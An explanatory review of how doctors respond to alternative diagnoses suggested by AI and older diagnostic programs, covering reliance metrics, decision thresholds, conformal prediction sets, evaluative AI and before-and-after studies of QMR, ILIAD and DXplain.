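# Can doctors and other experts act on an alternative diagnosis suggested by an AI system?

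## What it means to act on an alternative diagnosis, and how studies measure it

Diagnosis means finding the condition that explains a patient's symptoms, examination and test results. Doctors usually keep several candidates in mind, and they call the list, ranked by likelihood, a differential diagnosis. Computer programs have produced such lists for decades. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce them too, often with a written reason for each entry. These models can give a doctor one answer, or they can add other possibilities and explain them. Whether the additions help depends on the doctor, who has to tell the good ones from the bad and then act on them.

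In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough, a slight fever and a sharp pain in the right side of her chest when she breathes in. Her X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. The doctor suspects pneumonia. An AI system ranks pneumonia as most likely, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) second and viral pleurisy third. It lists embolism because her left calf is swollen and she got off a ten-hour flight four days ago. She has a clot, which antibiotics won't treat and which could kill her if left untreated. The doctor and the system's first suggestion are both wrong, but the system's second suggestion is correct.

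### Competing diagnoses and additional findings

Suppose the system also flags a small nodule in the woman's other lung. People might call both the clot and the nodule a "secondary diagnosis", but only the clot is an alternative diagnosis. It could explain the same pain and shadow that pneumonia would, so accepting it means considering pneumonia less likely. The nodule is an additional finding that can coexist with either condition, and the doctor can book a follow-up scan without revising the diagnosis. Evidence that doctors readily act on additional findings is therefore weak evidence that they will give up a diagnosis they already hold.

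The two can be hard to tell apart. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes PULSE, a system for diagnosing hormone disorders. In the paper's worked example, the answer is a lymphoma that arose in a thyroid with Hashimoto's thyroiditis, a chronic inflammation. A doctor who diagnosed only the thyroiditis would have been correct but would have missed the cancer.

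### Noticing, judging and acting

The doctor in the invented case first has to notice the second line, which is harder than it sounds. In an experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), the texts that listed five diagnoses averaged 209 words, compared with 63 for those that gave a single answer. People also skip what a system offers them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier question-answering experiment in which participants opened at least one of the linked sources only 22 to 28% of the time. Those participants were not doctors reading about a patient, who may take more care.

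The next step is to judge the suggestion against the findings, which takes more than knowing the name of the right disease. In Huang and colleagues' study, one junior specialist working without AI on 82 cases put the right diagnosis first in 15% of them but had it somewhere among four candidates in 63%. In about 40 cases, therefore, the doctor had listed the right diagnosis but ranked it too low. A system that only repeated the name would have added nothing in those cases, because the doctor needed a reason to move it up.

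Finally, the doctor acts by adopting the alternative or by ordering a test that could confirm it or rule it out, in this case a CT scan of the lung arteries. Whether a suspicion justifies a scan depends on how likely the clot is, how bad it would be to miss it and what the scan costs. If the doctor writes "pneumonia, exclude embolism" and sends the woman for the scan, he or she has done what she needed, but a researcher who scores only the first-named diagnosis will record an error that the advice failed to correct. If the doctor writes "pneumonia" and orders nothing, the researcher can't tell from this score whether the doctor overlooked the second line or read it and rejected it.

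### Why doctors stop looking

*Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) reviews thirty years of psychological research on how doctors reach a diagnosis. In a difficult case, a doctor forms a few hypotheses early, works out which findings each one predicts and looks for those findings. An experienced doctor with an easy case recognises the pattern and may not explicitly test any hypothesis. In complex cases, the early hypotheses often don't include the right diagnosis. The doctor then has to rethink the problem as results come in, which is harder after committing to one hypothesis.

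In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber and colleagues (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors collected from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Thirty-three of the patients died. The researchers found errors in thinking in 74% of the cases and organisational problems in 65%, which means many cases had both. The most common single cause was premature closure, in which doctors stop considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

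That last finding is probably the best reason to expect a list of suggested diagnoses to help. If the doctor knows what a pulmonary embolism looks like, one line of text might be enough to bring it to mind. The finding is also a reason for doubt, because a doctor who has stopped considering alternatives may not consider the AI's suggestions either. There are hints of both in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, a study of ISABEL, an older program that reminds doctors of diagnoses to consider. Participants revised their decisions more willingly in difficult cases than in easy ones, and some may have ignored relevant suggestions.

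Anchoring, which is closely related to premature closure, means staying too close to the first diagnosis one thought of or was shown. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study with junior doctors in their internship year, scored the two errors separately and found that they tended to occur together. An AI system can cause anchoring as well as reduce it. In the invented case, the doctor and the system start from the same wrong answer, and the doctor could easily take the agreement as confirmation.

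Elstein and Schwarz write that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases, and warn that researchers had studied mistakes far more than successes without establishing how common mistakes were. According to a 2013 case commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, typical estimates of the overall rate of diagnostic error are 10 to 15%, though neither autopsies nor malpractice claims give a complete count. If that range is roughly right, most of the diagnoses that an AI's list of alternatives could lead doctors to change are correct.

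### What the doctor sees beside a suggestion

Researchers have used the word "explanation" for quite different kinds of AI output. The simplest is a probability for each diagnosis, such as 70% for pneumonia and 20% for embolism. Another is a ranked list of diagnoses, which may omit the probabilities. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review, covers experiments with both, including one in which the system displayed its top three diagnoses. A prediction set is a variant that lists more diagnoses as the model's uncertainty increases.

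With images, a system can instead mark the region that most influenced its answer, or show similar past cases. Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, compared these two approaches in a study of 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. Retrieving past cases is the older idea. *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system* describes a program that ranks a database of skin images by their similarity to a new one in colour and texture, and displays the closest matches with their diagnostic reports.

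Language models can also give written reasoning for a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, write three kinds of text about the same 20 radiology cases: a single diagnosis with little or no justification, a list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, and a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis. GPT-4 generated each text separately, so the texts differ in content as well as format. For one woman with a tumour in the eye and masses in the liver, the step-by-step explanation gave the correct diagnosis, melanoma, which was missing from the list of five.

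Written reasons can also mislead readers. Elstein and Schwarz describe a finding from the psychology of judgement that people rate an event as more probable when they read a more detailed description of it, even if the short and long descriptions refer to the same event. Forty fluent words about embolism may therefore make embolism seem more likely, whether or not they contain any evidence.

### Measuring reliance

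Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on a list. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the lists had a top-1 accuracy of 65% and a top-5 accuracy of 80%, or 13 and 16 of 20 cases. In Huang and colleagues' study, PULSE had a top-1 accuracy of 57% and a top-4 accuracy of 79%, or 47 and 65 of 82 cases. The difference between the two totals matters more here than the totals themselves, because it is the number of cases in which the first suggestion was wrong but a doctor could find the correct diagnosis further down the list. There were only three such cases in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment and 18 in Huang and colleagues'.

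These figures describe the system. Researchers mostly use two terms to describe how doctors respond to it. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct advice. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Simpler measures count how often people agree with the system or switch to its answer, but a doctor can score highly on both by copying everything. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that appropriate reliance needs two measurements, one where the advice is good and one where it is bad.

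Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, lay out all eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision. The table shows how the simplest scoring scheme labels each one, and its last column marks the combinations that count towards two other measures. The correction rate (c) is the share of initially wrong diagnoses that become right after the doctor sees the advice, and the misleading rate (m) is the share of initially right diagnoses that become wrong.

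| Doctor's first diagnosis | AI advice | Doctor's final diagnosis | Label | Counts towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | c |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | c |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | m |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | |
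| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | m |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | |

The first row is odd because it labels a doctor who was wrong both before and after the advice as over-reliant, though the advice may have changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that counts only the four combinations in which either the person or the AI starts out right and the other wrong.

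Neither scheme easily fits a list of diagnoses, because each classifies advice as either right or wrong. In the invented case, the first suggestion is wrong and the second is right, so a doctor who stays with pneumonia over-relies on the first and under-relies on the alternative in the same decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so the definitions apply to doctors better than the results do.

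### From two rates to one change in accuracy

The correction and misleading rates together fix what happens to accuracy:

accuracy after = accuracy before + (1 − accuracy before) × c − accuracy before × m

Suppose a trainee working alone diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly. After seeing a list, the trainee corrects 30% of the 40 wrong diagnoses, a gain of 12, and abandons 5% of the 60 right ones, a loss of 3, ending with 69 correct. Suppose a specialist starts with 80 correct and has the same correction rate but a misleading rate of 10%. The specialist gains 6 (30% of 20) and loses 8 (10% of 80), ending with 78. The specialist's correction rate is three times the misleading rate, but accuracy still falls because the specialist started with four times as many right diagnoses as wrong ones.

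In general, accuracy rises only if c/m is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the initial accuracy. For a doctor who is initially right 60% of the time, c/m must be above 1.5. It must be above 4 at 80% and above 9 at 90%.

Summary figures therefore need careful reading. Huang and colleagues subtract the misleading rate from the correction rate and call the result net benefit. The specialist above would have a net benefit of 20 points but would be less accurate than before. The measure doesn't mislead in their own data, because none of their junior specialists got more than 47% of cases right alone, and below 50% a positive net benefit always means higher accuracy. With stronger doctors or easier cases, net benefit could be positive even when accuracy fell.

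A correction rate also depends on its denominator. Huang and colleagues report rates of 35 to 47% for five junior specialists who reconsidered their diagnoses after reading PULSE's output. One caption defines the rate over all initially wrong diagnoses, as the equation requires, but the main text appears to limit it to cases in which doctor and system had disagreed. If a doctor makes 40 errors, the system makes the same error in 10 of those cases, and the doctor corrects 12 of the other 30, the rate is 30% by the first definition and 40% by the second.

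### What each kind of study can show

In a vignette study, doctors diagnose written or recorded cases instead of treating patients. The researchers know the right answer, can give every doctor the same case and can plant wrong advice. In *Swapping Horses Midstream*, Eva, Link and colleagues (2010) had 256 physicians commit to an impression halfway through a simulated case of possible heart disease, to learn what makes them change their minds. But no patient suffers if the doctor errs, and somebody else has already picked out the findings. Researchers also often choose hard cases, so many doctors start with a wrong diagnosis that advice could correct, and few start with a right one that it could spoil. A before-and-after study, which may also use vignettes, records each doctor's diagnosis, shows the advice and asks again, so it measures c and m directly. However, a second look can help by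 itself. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* cites several studies in which further analysis improved final diagnoses without AI, so the design needs a comparison group that reconsiders without advice. A randomised trial in routine care can show whether the system changes the scans doctors order, the treatments they give and how patients fare. It usually cannot measure c and m, because hardly any doctors on a busy ward write down a first diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the true diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never.

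## Theory: when a longer list should help and when it should mislead

Given the doctor's findings, the woman in the invented case is more likely to have pneumonia than an embolism. A doctor who had to choose one diagnosis should choose pneumonia, even after seeing embolism listed second. Whether to send her for a scan is a separate decision, and medicine has had a formula for decisions of that kind since the 1970s.

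### When an unlikely diagnosis deserves a test

In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease has to be before treating it does more good than harm. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

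p = H / (H + B)

and the doctor should treat if p is any higher. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example at one end, since doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. At the other end is chemotherapy for a suspicious lesion in the lung, where they want to be almost certain first.

For pulmonary embolism, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, supply figures. They put the death rate at 25% without heparin, a blood thinner, and at 2.5 to 7.5% with it, so treatment saves 17.5 to 22.5 of every 100 patients who have a clot. It also causes life-threatening bleeding, in 5% of patients at worst. With the smallest benefit and the largest harm, the threshold is 5 / (5 + 17.5), or 22%. Their best case comes to 1.6%. (That fits a bleeding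 risk of 0.37%. The paper prints 0.037%, which would make the threshold 0.16%.)

Suppose the woman has a 15% chance of embolism and a 70% chance of pneumonia. On the worst-case figures, 15% is too low to start blood thinners straight away. But the doctor can also order a test, and Pauker and Kassirer showed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) that this option replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the lower one (the testing threshold), treat without testing if it is above the upper one (the test-treatment threshold), and otherwise test, then treat or not according to the result.

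de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out the formulas. Se is the test's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it detects, and Sp is its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears:

testing threshold = (1 − Sp) × H / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

test-treatment threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

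If the CT scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% (round numbers for the example), the worst-case thresholds are 1.6% and 73%. Her 15% falls between them, so she should have the scan, even though pneumonia is more than four times as likely.

Of 1,000 patients like her, 150 would have a clot. Giving all 1,000 blood thinners would save about 26 lives and cause about 43 serious bleeds among the 850 who didn't need the drug. Scanning all of them and treating only those with a positive scan would save about 24 lives and cause about two such bleeds. The formulas leave out any harm from the scan itself, which de Rooij and colleagues note can change the decision for a patient only just above the testing threshold, but she is well above it. If a bleed counts the same as a death, the scan would have to seriously harm about 2% of patients before neither scanning nor treating became the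 better choice.

In the best case, with a bleeding risk of 0.37%, the test-treatment threshold drops to about 14%. Under the theory, the doctor should then give her blood thinners at once, because relying on a scan that misses one clot in ten would lead to more deaths than treating everybody.

Few doctors would do that. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, most experts recommend blood thinners only when the probability of embolism exceeds 95%. There is a similar gap for tuberculosis. De Rooij and colleagues report calculated treatment thresholds of around 2 to 3%, while most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50%. The doctors aren't obviously wrong. They may consider a death they caused worse than one they failed to prevent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues expect that strictly following the low thresholds would lead to a lot of wasteful care. *The threshold model revisited*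 (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) also points out a limit of the formula, which counts the same outcome twice when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second clot in someone who has already had one.

Most of this does little to weaken the case for testing, because even a doctor who needs to be very sure before treating should test at a much lower probability. In one set of vignettes that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors would treat a stable hospital patient with HIV for tuberculosis only once its probability reached about 80%. The testing threshold calculated from that figure was 8%. For acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies that includes heart attacks, *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* gives a testing threshold of 2.0%. With thresholds this low, the second or third diagnosis on a list can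 easily be probable enough to deserve a test.

A study that scores only the final diagnosis can miss a large effect of the alternative. Suppose two doctors see the same 1,000 patients on paper and write "pneumonia" every time. One also orders a scan for everybody because the AI system listed embolism second, while the other orders nothing. Both would score 70%, but the first doctor would find about 135 clots and the second would find none.

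Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, give two objections to scoring doctors only on whether their diagnosis is correct. First, suppose a photo shows skin features that usually mean melanoma but occasionally mean psoriasis. If the patient has psoriasis, a doctor who said melanoma would be marked wrong despite giving the best reading of the photo. Second, even when psoriasis is more likely, the doctor may do better to follow up as though it were melanoma, because missing a melanoma does much more harm. Asking doctors what they would do next, as well as what they think the patient has, avoids much of this problem.

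The thresholds also give doctors a reason to ignore some suggestions. If embolism had a probability of 1%, it would fall below the threshold for scanning. A ranking without probabilities doesn't help the doctor decide which suggestions to ignore, since the second diagnosis could have a probability of 30% or 1%.

### A list with a known error rate

Printing a probability beside each diagnosis is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 15% of the patients given a 15% chance of embolism turn out to have one. Hullman and colleagues explain that the scores from a typical image classifier look like probabilities but often aren't calibrated, and that calibrating them across many possible diagnoses takes a lot of data.

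Conformal prediction asks for less. It takes whatever scores the classifier produces and turns them into a prediction set that contains the right diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance. The usual version works like this:

1. Set aside some cases with known diagnoses that the classifier didn't train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, find the score the classifier gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 1. A large result means that the classifier did badly on that case.
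3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the acceptable error rate. This is the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, subtract each possible diagnosis's score from 1 and include every diagnosis for which the result is no larger than the cutoff.

With 19 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 18th smallest result, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the three largest results are 0.71, 0.88 and 0.97, the cutoff is 0.88, and the set includes any diagnosis with a score of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the classifier gives the woman scores of 0.70 for pneumonia, 0.15 for embolism, 0.10 for viral pleurisy and 0.05 for something else, her set is pneumonia and embolism. A patient with 0.95 for pneumonia would get a set containing only pneumonia, and a patient with four diagnoses at 0.25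 each would get all four.

If the new patient is the same sort of patient as the 19, the result for her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places when ranked among theirs. In 18 of those places it is no larger than the cutoff, so the list includes the true diagnosis 90% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is bad, but a bad classifier needs long lists to reach 90%.

But the 90% is an average in two ways. First, it is an average over possible calibration samples. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, give a formula for how much the true rate varies from one sample to the next. With 19 cases, it implies that about one sample in 12 would produce sets that include the right diagnosis less than 80% of the time. With 999 cases, the rate would nearly always be within two percentage points of 90%.

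The other, which matters more for alternative diagnoses, is that the 90% is an average over patients, not a guarantee for each one. If 900 patients in 1,000 have common conditions that the sets always include, and 100 have rare ones that the sets always miss, the method meets its target exactly while failing every patient who needed an unusual suggestion. Hullman and colleagues complain that applied papers occasionally call these sets "personalized", even though no method can guarantee 90% for each individual without further assumptions about the data. Some versions aim for 90% within chosen groups of patients, but they need more cases.

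All of this assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If a hospital calibrates the system on its winter patients and keeps using it in summer, or shares it with a hospital that sees different diseases, the 90% may no longer hold.

### Adding what the doctor knows

Suppose the classifier sees only the X-ray, and the doctor has also felt the patient's swollen calf. If the classifier gives a calibrated 15% probability of embolism, the doctor can correctly combine it with the calf finding. If a swollen calf is six times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one, whatever the X-ray looks like, the odds of embolism rise from 15:85 to 90:85, a probability of 51%. A doctor who simply accepted the 15% would be ignoring the swollen calf.

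A prediction set that contains pneumonia and embolism doesn't show which is likelier or by how much, so the doctor has no number to multiply. Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best use of such a set is underdefined, even for a doctor who has only the information the classifier had. They describe several rules a doctor might follow, which can lead to very different decisions.

Suppose that before seeing the set, the doctor estimated an 80% chance of pneumonia, 5% of embolism and 15% of pleurisy. One rule is to give the set its advertised 90% and divide that in proportion to those estimates, which leaves embolism at about 5%. Another is to treat everything in the set as equally likely and everything outside it as impossible, which puts embolism at 50%. On the worst-case figures, a doctor with no scanner should withhold blood thinners at 5% and give them at 50%, so the choice of rule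 decides the treatment. A third rule is to ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome, among the diagnoses in the set, is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best rule for someone who wants to limit the worst case and knows nothing except the set. That goal is sometimes reasonable in medicine, but a doctor who followed the rule for every patient would order a lot of scans.

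A doctor who knew exactly how findings relate to diseases would learn nothing from a prediction set, because they could already work out everything in it from the findings. Prediction sets can therefore help only doctors whose knowledge has gaps, and the right way to use one depends on where those gaps are.

Straitouri and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the expert to pick a diagnosis from the set. A longer set omits the right answer less often but gives the expert more to sort out, so they search for the target rate of including the right answer at which the expert should do best. Their estimate that experts would make about 80% fewer errors this way comes from a simulation of how experts choose, but Hullman and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people forced to choose from a set also became more accurate.

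If experts must choose from sets that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, they can't be right more than 90% of the time. The doctor who suspects embolism after feeling the patient's calf, but finds it missing from the set, would have to choose another diagnosis or use the off switch that Straitouri and colleagues would allow in extreme circumstances. Their approach makes most sense when the expert has little information that the classifier lacks. That may be true of someone labelling images, but it is less likely for a doctor who can examine the patient.

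### What the list leaves out

Doctors may ignore an alternative diagnosis or weigh it badly. Older research predicts that a list will also stop them from considering anything that isn't on it.

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge the branching diagrams that engineers use to sort the things that can go wrong with a system. They used the example of a car that fails to start and varied how the diagram was organised. According to the abstract, people were "quite insensitive" to what was missing from the diagram. People also rated a branch as more important when it was split into two, although the problems it covered were the same.

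A differential diagnosis is a similar kind of diagram. If the AI system had offered the woman's doctor pneumonia, viral pleurisy and a cracked rib, the list would have looked just as complete as the one with embolism on it, and the doctor might well have stopped after considering those three. The splitting result suggests that a list with separate lines for bacterial, viral and aspiration pneumonia might make pneumonia as a whole seem more likely than a list with one line for it. Language models can split their answers in many ways.

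In the two studies with countable lists, the lists had about as many chances to mislead by this kind of omission as to help. Huang and colleagues' system, PULSE, left the right diagnosis off its list in 17 cases, and its alternatives could help a doctor in 18. For Spitzer and colleagues' GPT-4 lists, the counts were four and three. The omissions probably do harm in fewer cases than this, because a list that omits the right diagnosis only hurts a doctor who would otherwise have found it, and the cases the system gets wrong are often hard for doctors too. Newer models should also omit the right diagnosis less often, but doctors will then have less reason to look for omissions.

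It is uncertain how well the fault-tree result applies to medicine. Doctors have spent years learning the possible causes of chest pain, while most people haven't studied what can go wrong with a car. But knowledge alone doesn't seem to protect doctors from premature closure. A prediction set has the advantage of a stated omission rate, but it can include only diagnoses that the classifier can score, so a disease left out of the classifier will never appear, whatever the target rate.

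### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem starts with giving a recommendation at all. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is, whether or not he is confident, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any other option you raise. Most AI systems that support decisions behave like Bluster. Miller wants them to behave like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

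His worked example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions in seven categories. It highlights the three that are reasonably likely, without choosing between them, and the doctor can open any of them to see the evidence. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the evidence in favour is the lesion's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and the fact that it sometimes bleeds. The evidence against is its asymmetric shape, itchiness and a recent change of colour. The doctor weighs the evidence and decides. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar working tool, which shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

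The best argument for the idea is that a doctor whose first diagnosis is wrong most needs evidence against it, and an evaluative system would supply that evidence. An ordinary explanation supports the system's answer. Even when it compares that answer with an alternative, it explains why the alternative is wrong, so if the system and the doctor both favour pneumonia, nothing on the screen will count against pneumonia. An evaluative system would show that pneumonia doesn't explain the swollen calf or the ten-hour flight. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds for doctors in general, the system only needs to help them challenge their early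 hypotheses, not stop them from forming any.

Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort than a recommendation does, and he expects people to like it less. When he asked the audience at a talk, only three out of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But he also cites experiments in which participants least liked the designs that made them think harder, and what people do with a tool is probably a better guide than which imaginary friend they say they prefer. He recommends the approach for decisions with medium or high stakes where there is time to explore, and concedes that Bluster can be useful when stakes are low or time is short. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) makes much the same distinction, and names medicine among the fields that the approach should suit. An emergency department doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the stakes are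 high and there isn't much time.

Miller also says that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too. He answers that weighing evidence for and against one's own ideas is closer to how people naturally reason. That is plausible, but only an experiment can show whether people would ignore the evidence.

The information the system withholds is a harder problem. Miller suggests highlighting the options that are almost as likely as the top one, and perhaps hiding the probabilities themselves, because people may fixate on the highest. This could harm the woman in the invented case. At 15% against 70%, embolism might not be highlighted, because the filter ignores how dangerous a clot is. If it were highlighted but the probabilities were hidden, the doctor still couldn't compare its probability with a testing threshold. The system could filter by expected harm instead,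 but somebody would have to decide how much each kind of harm counts, and Miller acknowledges that his framework doesn't help with values.

Hiding the first suggestion is also a loss if it is usually better than the doctor's own. In Huang and colleagues' study, PULSE's first suggestion was usually better than that of every junior specialist, so any of them would have done better on average by copying it. Hullman and colleagues point out more generally that if a person knows nothing that the model doesn't, letting the model decide should give the best results. The case for withholding a recommendation therefore depends on the doctor having something to add that they would be less likely to contribute after seeing the recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that evidence without a recommendation made people more accurate and less reliant on the system,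 though under-reliance rose slightly, as one would expect.

One design that Miller lists for future research might avoid most of that drawback. The doctor explores the case and chooses a diagnosis first. Only if the system's assessment differs from the doctor's by more than a set amount does it show a warning, with its own most likely diagnoses for the doctor to consider. A doctor who had written "pneumonia" for a patient with a probable clot would get the warning, and a doctor who was already right usually would not. For the woman with a 15% chance of embolism, the system would show no warning unless the trigger took the danger of a missed clot into account.

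## Before-and-after studies of early diagnosis programs, 1990s to 2012

Decades before chatbots, doctors could enter a patient's findings into a computer and get back a ranked list of diagnoses. Three of the best-known programs were QMR (Quick Medical Reference), ILIAD and DXplain. Early evaluations mostly tested such programs alone, by counting how often they listed the right diagnosis. In 1996 R. A. Miller (not the Miller who proposed evaluative AI) suggested that the real test was whether doctors did better with the program than without it. Berner (2003), in *Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, quotes his proposal and notes that researchers still disagreed about how to carry it out. Most researchers who tried this had doctors diagnose a written case, consult the program and then diagnose the case again.

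### How the programs made their lists

Each program stored a profile of every disease it covered, recording how the disease related to symptoms, signs and test results. The doctor picked out the findings in a case and entered them in terms the program could recognise. The program then compared the findings with its profiles and ranked the diseases that fitted best.

The programs' disease profiles differed in what they contained. ILIAD estimated a probability for each diagnosis and could suggest next steps to help distinguish the candidates. QMR used rough ratings on five-point scales instead of statistics, and could show two diseases side by side for the doctor to compare. In the late 1990s, researchers tested versions covering 920 diseases (ILIAD) and 623 (QMR). DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed and has run since 1987, had more than 2,400 disease profiles by 2012.

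Entering the findings took a long time. The programs usually ran separately from the hospital's records, so doctors had to re-enter what they had already written in the notes, and few were motivated enough to do it regularly. Developers who tried to connect the programs to electronic records found it hard to turn a doctor's narrative into structured terms. Language models can read the narrative as written, which removes most of this obstacle.

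The doctor also had to choose which findings to enter. Any doctor would enter the cough, fever, chest pain and X-ray shadow of the woman in the invented case. But a doctor thinking only of pneumonia might leave out the swollen calf and the ten-hour flight, and the program would then have little evidence for ranking embolism highly. This affects how to interpret nearly every result below, and doctors who describe a case to a chatbot still make the same choice.

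### Twice as many gains as losses

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) is the largest of these studies. It took place at three American academic medical centres that had played no part in developing the programs. The 216 participants were 72 faculty internists, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 final-year medical students. The researchers wrote up 36 difficult cases from real patients. After some training, each participant worked through nine of them, first alone and then with either ILIAD or QMR, and wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses each time.

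The researchers lost one participant's data, which left 215 people with nine cases each, or 1,935 pairs of lists. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% after it. The counts behind those percentages are more informative:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list after | Not on the list after | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
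| Not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

If a diagnosis counts as right whenever the correct condition is anywhere on the participant's list, participants who had missed the condition added it 232 times out of 1,171, a correction rate of about 20%. Those who had already listed it dropped it 117 times out of 764, a misleading rate of about 15%.

Accuracy rose mainly because the participants started from a low level. With these two rates, the formula given earlier puts the break-even point at an initial accuracy of 56%. A group that listed the right diagnosis more often than that before consulting the program would have become less accurate. The rates would probably change with easier cases, because doctors would be surer of their right answers and the programs would make fewer mistakes. The 56% is therefore only a rough guide to when consulting a program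 could lower accuracy in ordinary cases.

Students gained more than residents and faculty, although the difference only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.048). *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, which reports a later trial with family doctors, gives the result without the students as a rise from 46.4% to 50.8%. The totals imply that the students rose from about 26% to about 35%. Their gain was roughly twice that of the qualified doctors, but they still finished well below the doctors' starting level.

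Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list, and the average score rose from 5.7 to 6.1. Cohen's d, which divides a change by the spread of the scores, was 0.20 for ILIAD, conventionally a small effect, and 0.45 for QMR, just below the 0.5 considered medium. ILIAD covered more diseases and gave their probabilities, so these features were not enough to make a program more helpful.

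### How good the lists were

*Effects of a decision support system on the diagnostic accuracy of users* (Elstein, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) reports an earlier, small pilot of ILIAD by several of the same researchers. Six general internists, four residents and six final-year students each worked through nine cases from which the researchers had removed the definitive findings. Participants could list up to six diagnoses and up to three next steps.

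ILIAD's lists contained the correct diagnosis in only 38% of cases, about midway between the rates for the residents and the internists, so the internists were consulting a program less accurate than they were. In over 70% of cases, the consultation didn't change the position of the correct diagnosis on the participant's own list. Most of this lack of movement may be due to the program rather than to stubbornness, because in 62% of cases ILIAD hadn't listed the correct diagnosis and so gave the participant nothing useful to adopt.

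Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (1999) directly examined the quality of the lists in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*. They recruited 108 doctors, mostly internists and family physicians who already used QMR, and randomly assigned each to one of three sets of eight written cases. The cases varied in difficulty and in how good QMR's information was likely to be, based on its performance in an earlier study. As in the pilot, no case included a definitive test result.

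The doctors did better on easier cases and on cases where QMR could supply better information. They were also more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it. The researchers took this as a sign that the program helped doctors recall diagnoses they already knew, which fits the idea that many errors come from premature closure (settling on a diagnosis too early) rather than ignorance. However, this evidence is limited because the researchers recorded diagnoses only after the doctors had used QMR. Some of the doctors who chose the displayed diagnosis would have chosen it anyway, and a case in which the findings point clearly to one disease is easier for both doctors and programs.

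Experts thought poorly of more than half of QMR's top 20 suggestions, but doctors could still pick out the helpful ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to show doctors several diagnoses, because it suggests that a list with many irrelevant entries can still be useful, even if it is annoying to read.

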